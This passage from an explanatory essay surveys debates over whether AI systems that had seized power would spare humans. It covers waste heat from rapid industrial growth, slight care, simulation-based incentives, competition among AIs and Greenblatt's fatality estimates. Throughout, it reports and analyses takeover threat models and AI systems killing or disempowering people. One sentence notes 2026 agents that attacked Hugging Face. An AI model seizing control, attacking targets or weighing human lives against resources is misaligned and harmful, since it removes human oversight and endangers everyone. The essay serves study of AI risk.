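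Today's computers use much more energy than that, so the number would be smaller for them. Seizing farmland could also mean fighting a war. As long as a war would be expensive, people can offer Grace's simplest kind of deal, in which each side stays out of the other's way. That offer is worth less to the machine as it gets better at fighting. Soares also expects an AI to take people apart once it is capable enough to make better trading partners from their atoms.

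### Ten doublings of industry

Christiano thought pollution from fast industrial growth was a more plausible danger than a Dyson shell. The simplest kind of pollution is heat, because nearly all the energy a factory or computer uses on Earth ends up warming the planet.

The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back into space. Its effective temperature, the temperature at which a perfectly black object of the same size would radiate that much, is about 255 kelvin, or −18°C. (The surface is warmer because greenhouse gases trap heat.) Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature. To raise the effective temperature by ten degrees, the total heat must therefore rise by a factor of

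(265 / 255)⁴ ≈ 1.17

Industry would have to supply the additional 17 per cent, about 2 × 10¹⁶ watts. That is roughly a thousand times humanity's present use of about 2 × 10¹³ watts, or ten doublings.

| Doublings | Energy use compared with today | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Rise in effective temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 times | 0.5% | 0.3°C |
| 7 | 128 times | 2% | 1.3°C |
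| 9 | 512 times | 9% | 5°C |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 17% | 10°C |
| 11 | 2,048 times | 34% | 19°C |

The surface would warm at least as much as the effective temperature, and probably a good deal more, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. The oceans would delay the warming by years or decades but wouldn't prevent it.

If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, ten doublings would take about 350 years. A machine whose factories could build more factories might double its energy use every year, or even every month, and complete ten doublings in ten years or ten months. Most of the warming comes in the last three doublings. At one doubling a month, people would have about three months between a change no larger than the global warming so far and one that could ruin most harvests.

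The machine could avoid this by moving its industry into space sooner or by pausing while it built shelters for people, but either would take time. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth fit for people would delay it by closer to a month than a year. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. He thinks the AIs would lose well under a billionth of everything they could eventually reach. As a rough check, if a machine spread through the universe for ten billion years, a one-year delay would be a ten-billionth of that time.

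Only a patient machine would lose little by the delay. If a machine valued everything that happened a year later half as much, waiting a month would reduce the value of all it hoped to gain by nearly 6 per cent. Greenblatt notes that most such machines would also care less about taking over and be more willing to make deals with people. A machine completely indifferent to people wouldn't wait at all unless it gained something by it.

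### How much is slight care?

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the question in 2025, in the online supplement to their book. *Can the AI be satisfied* accepts that leaving people alone "wouldn't be that expensive", but points out that it wouldn't be free. It compares people with chimpanzees. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, although many people love them and hardly anyone wants them dead, because enough people care more about land and wood than about chimpanzees to destroy the animals' habitat.

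Chimpanzees are a better example than ants because people care about them. But the people who would pay to save their forests are mostly not the ones clearing them, who may need the land to feed themselves. A single machine with a slight wish to keep humans alive would not have to persuade anyone else. The comparison better fits a world of many machines, where the ones that cared about humans might not control the ones that were building.

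The main disagreement is over how likely an AI is to care about humans even slightly. *Resources for Chapter 5* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* holds that this is unlikely. Soares thinks that making an AI care slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it care properly. Christiano expects preferences to form messily. He sees many ways a mind might come to care a little about the civilisation that made it, and knows of no plausible account of AI psychology under which people could be confident that it wouldn't.

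One reader asked Soares why the language models of 2023, which already seemed to care about people, didn't count as evidence against him. The answer in the thread was that a model can predict what a caring person would write without caring itself. Models' behavior when caring requires giving something up is better evidence, and in 2026 it was mixed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face rarely acted on their doubts, while Anthropic's research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. A weak regard for people might also grow or disappear as a system became more capable.

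A machine that cared slightly about humans might still set aside nothing for them, depending on the kind of caring. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compared this to shopping for fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples.

The same problem arises with galaxies. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* estimates that a civilisation from Earth could still reach about 4 billion of them. A billionth of that is four galaxies, or perhaps 400 billion stars. Suppose a machine scores one point for each galaxy and two points if humanity survives. It values humanity as much as two galaxies, so it would let us die to gain four. Suppose another machine scores the natural logarithm of the number of galaxies it has, so that going from 2 to 4 counts for as much as going from 2 billion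 to 4 billion. Losing four galaxies out of 4 billion lowers this machine's score by about a billionth of a point. It would give them up to save humanity even if our survival added only two billionths of a point.

Greenblatt replied that he means caring enough to give up a certain share of one's resources, whatever else that share could be used for. He thinks this is a natural way to care, and that it doesn't require the machine to value each new galaxy less than the last. A critic in the same discussion thought this way of caring was a human quirk that a superintelligence would be unlikely to share. Nobody has evidence about how a mind with billions of galaxies would choose. But if the critics are right, Christiano's figure of a billionth is less reassuring than it sounds, because it is a billionth of an enormous amount.

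An AI might also care about the wrong thing. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something rather like humans, but he doesn't expect that to save us. People who want to preserve nature may also want to end the suffering of wild animals or adjust the landscape to their taste. If an AI treated humanity the same way, it might keep an improved imitation of us, which Soares counts as killing us.

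### Respect for beings that already exist

Another reader of *But why would the AI kill us* suggested that an AI might leave people alone without being fond of them, because an AI trained on human writing could learn to respect the boundaries of any being whose interests matter. Such an AI would not want to create humans if none existed, but it would avoid harming existing humans, just as it would avoid harming a species of intelligent octopus.

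*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* uses the octopus too. If people discovered an octopus civilisation and could keep it alive safely using almost no resources, they probably wouldn't let it die out. The post argues that training on human data might give AIs a similar attitude toward humans. It also argues that the comparison with farm animals may be too gloomy. Chickens suffer in factory farms because people want their meat and eggs, but a mature superintelligence would have no use for humans and so no reason to keep them in bad conditions.

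Respect of this kind would avoid the problem of the peaches and apples. A rule against killing people limits what the machine may do, so the machine wouldn't have to compare humanity with the best possible use of the same matter. Greenblatt observes that even people with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

Critics usually reply that people have not behaved like this when land was at stake. A reader of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* cited indigenous peoples and extinct species, and asked why AIs trained on human data would do better. A critic of Greenblatt called respect for existing beings a very narrow target among all the attitudes a mind could have, and said that anyone with good reason to expect it would have solved most of the alignment problem. Greenblatt answered that humans have some of this respect even though it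 is a narrow target. Both replies are fair, but humans are a single example, and they evolved among others of roughly equal strength who could punish them for breaking the rules.

### Buyers and judges elsewhere

The machine might also spare people because someone else wanted it to. In a 2022 post about decision theory, Soares allowed that a machine might scan human brains before killing everyone, in case it later met aliens who would trade for the scans. He thought people who survived this way would owe their survival to the aliens' compassion, not to any goodwill in the machine.

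Christiano also suggested that a civilisation that kept control of its AIs could run simulations of AIs that had wrongly concluded they had conquered the world, and reward the ones that treated people kindly. A real conqueror couldn't be sure it wasn't in such a simulation, so it might be kind for the sake of the reward even if it didn't care about people at all. If it put the chance at one in a million and expected a reward of a thousandth of a universe, it would gain a billionth of a universe on average by being kind, as much as Christiano's highest estimate of what it would gain by killing everyone.

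Soares doesn't rule out people ending up in an alien zoo. But he argued in 2022 that someone would have to give the machine something it wanted in return, and that distant benefactors have countless other uses for their resources. Commenters on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* raised the further difficulty that different buyers might want different things. Some might want a living civilisation with its own star, and others an untouched copy in storage. One commenter thought such buyers would respect our wishes about as much as we respect those of trees, and much less than we respect those of dogs. Greenblatt was more hopeful, and thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something as bad for people as death.

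People can't test any of this or do much to influence it. It also does little to support the claim that a superintelligence would ignore humans, since a machine that preserved them for sale, or because someone might be watching, would be attending closely to them.

### More than one machine

A reader objected that Soares, by writing about "the AI", assumes a single machine in charge of the world. If there were many machines, none could simply take what it wanted. They might need contracts, property rights and a reputation for keeping their word, and the same rules could protect people.

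Another reader replied that the machines could agree to divide the universe among themselves and exclude humans from the negotiations. A further commenter added that colonial powers fought one another constantly, and this didn't help the people whose countries they took. Rules protect those who can enforce them or have an ally who will. Humans might have such an ally if some of the machines cared about them.

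Competition between AIs could also increase what each one gives up by sparing humans. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. If they all slow down by a few days, together they lose almost nothing, just as an AI without rivals might lose only a billionth of the universe through a delay. But an AI that slows down alone may lose a large part of its share to the others, and could lose everything it has.

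In SayIt's *2025 10 20 conversation with plex* (2025), one speaker makes a similar point about Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent Minds look after humans. The speaker thinks this works because the Minds share a commitment to being good to sentient life and would unite against any Mind that broke it. The speaker also thinks competition would take over if the most powerful agents had no stable values that took care of humans.

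*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, from December 2025, describes the worst case, in which AIs multiply until resources run short and lose any values that don't help them multiply, including whatever regard for people their makers gave them. Millidge then asks whether competition destroys all values, and looks for evidence in nature, including bacteria and plankton.

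### Bees and jellyfish

In his essay on unequal species, Kiel Brennan-Marquez had already used nature as evidence for coexistence. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among them, though the wolves could easily eat their young. Biologists think the wolves catch rodents more easily near the monkeys and keep other predators away. People could probably wipe out bees but protect them because they pollinate plants. A diver who sees a jellyfish usually just swims round it.

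Brennan-Marquez argues that even if a superintelligence were far more capable than any animal, this would give no reason to expect the balance to change, because greater ability makes it easier to destroy others but also easier to avoid them or work with them. He acknowledges that everything then depends on which course is easiest for the machine. His argument doesn't show that avoiding humans would be easiest, so it supports uncertainty more than his conclusion that disaster is quite unlikely.

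The balance between humans and other species did change when humans became more capable. People and their livestock now outweigh all wild mammals by more than twenty to one, and people have cleared nearly half of the world's trees. Bees are useful to people and jellyfish live where people don't, but wolves and aurochs, the wild ancestors of cattle, lived where people wanted to farm. Wolves disappeared from much of Europe, and the aurochs died out in 1627.

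### Estimates of how many people would die

Greenblatt tried to put numbers on these arguments. He assumed that AIs with goals their developers hadn't intended had seized effectively all power, and estimated that about half of the people alive would then die and that the chance of human extinction would be 25 per cent. He attributed about 15 percentage points of the extinction risk to industrial expansion, 4 to AIs that actively want people dead, and about 5 to the takeover itself.

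He reached the figure for industry in stages. He thought it about 85 per cent likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because others would reward them. He put the chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough at about 20 per cent, because the AIs might be impatient, race one another, or never get round to acting on it. That left roughly a 70 per cent chance that a small motive would exist and be enough. He then adjusted for the possibility of stronger motives and of AIs that didn't want to expand quickly.

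When discussing deaths during the takeover, Greenblatt compared AIs with the leaders of human coups, who usually kill only a small part of the population. Readers objected that coup leaders need people to govern and AIs might not. Greenblatt also suggested that sparing people could help an AI keep human allies while it still needed them.

He called the post "pretty low-effort notes", and the figures are guesses. In later comments he became less optimistic. He gave about a 35 per cent chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He thought it about 75 per cent likely that trade with beings nobody has met would give AIs enough incentive to do so, provided that they cared about such trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people,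 from about 25 per cent to 35 per cent.

The estimates also depend on what counts as survival. Greenblatt notes that a machine with only a very small motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and keep people in shelters, or scan their brains and run them as programs. He thinks that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of the machine's resources, and that keeping people only as programs might take closer to a trillionth. He counts scanning someone without consent as death unless that person would accept it after thinking it over.

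*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, which people were still citing in these debates in February 2026, predicts a better outcome for those who survive. Humanity would get a tiny share of the universe but could live very well on it, because a superintelligence would manage that share as well as physics allows. People would never get more, and they would have no say in what happened to the rest. In the discussion below the post, its author concedes that a superintelligence could preserve humanity with even fewer resources by keeping only our genetic data and an archive of the internet. It could then recreate humanity at a more convenient time, though everyone alive today would be dead.
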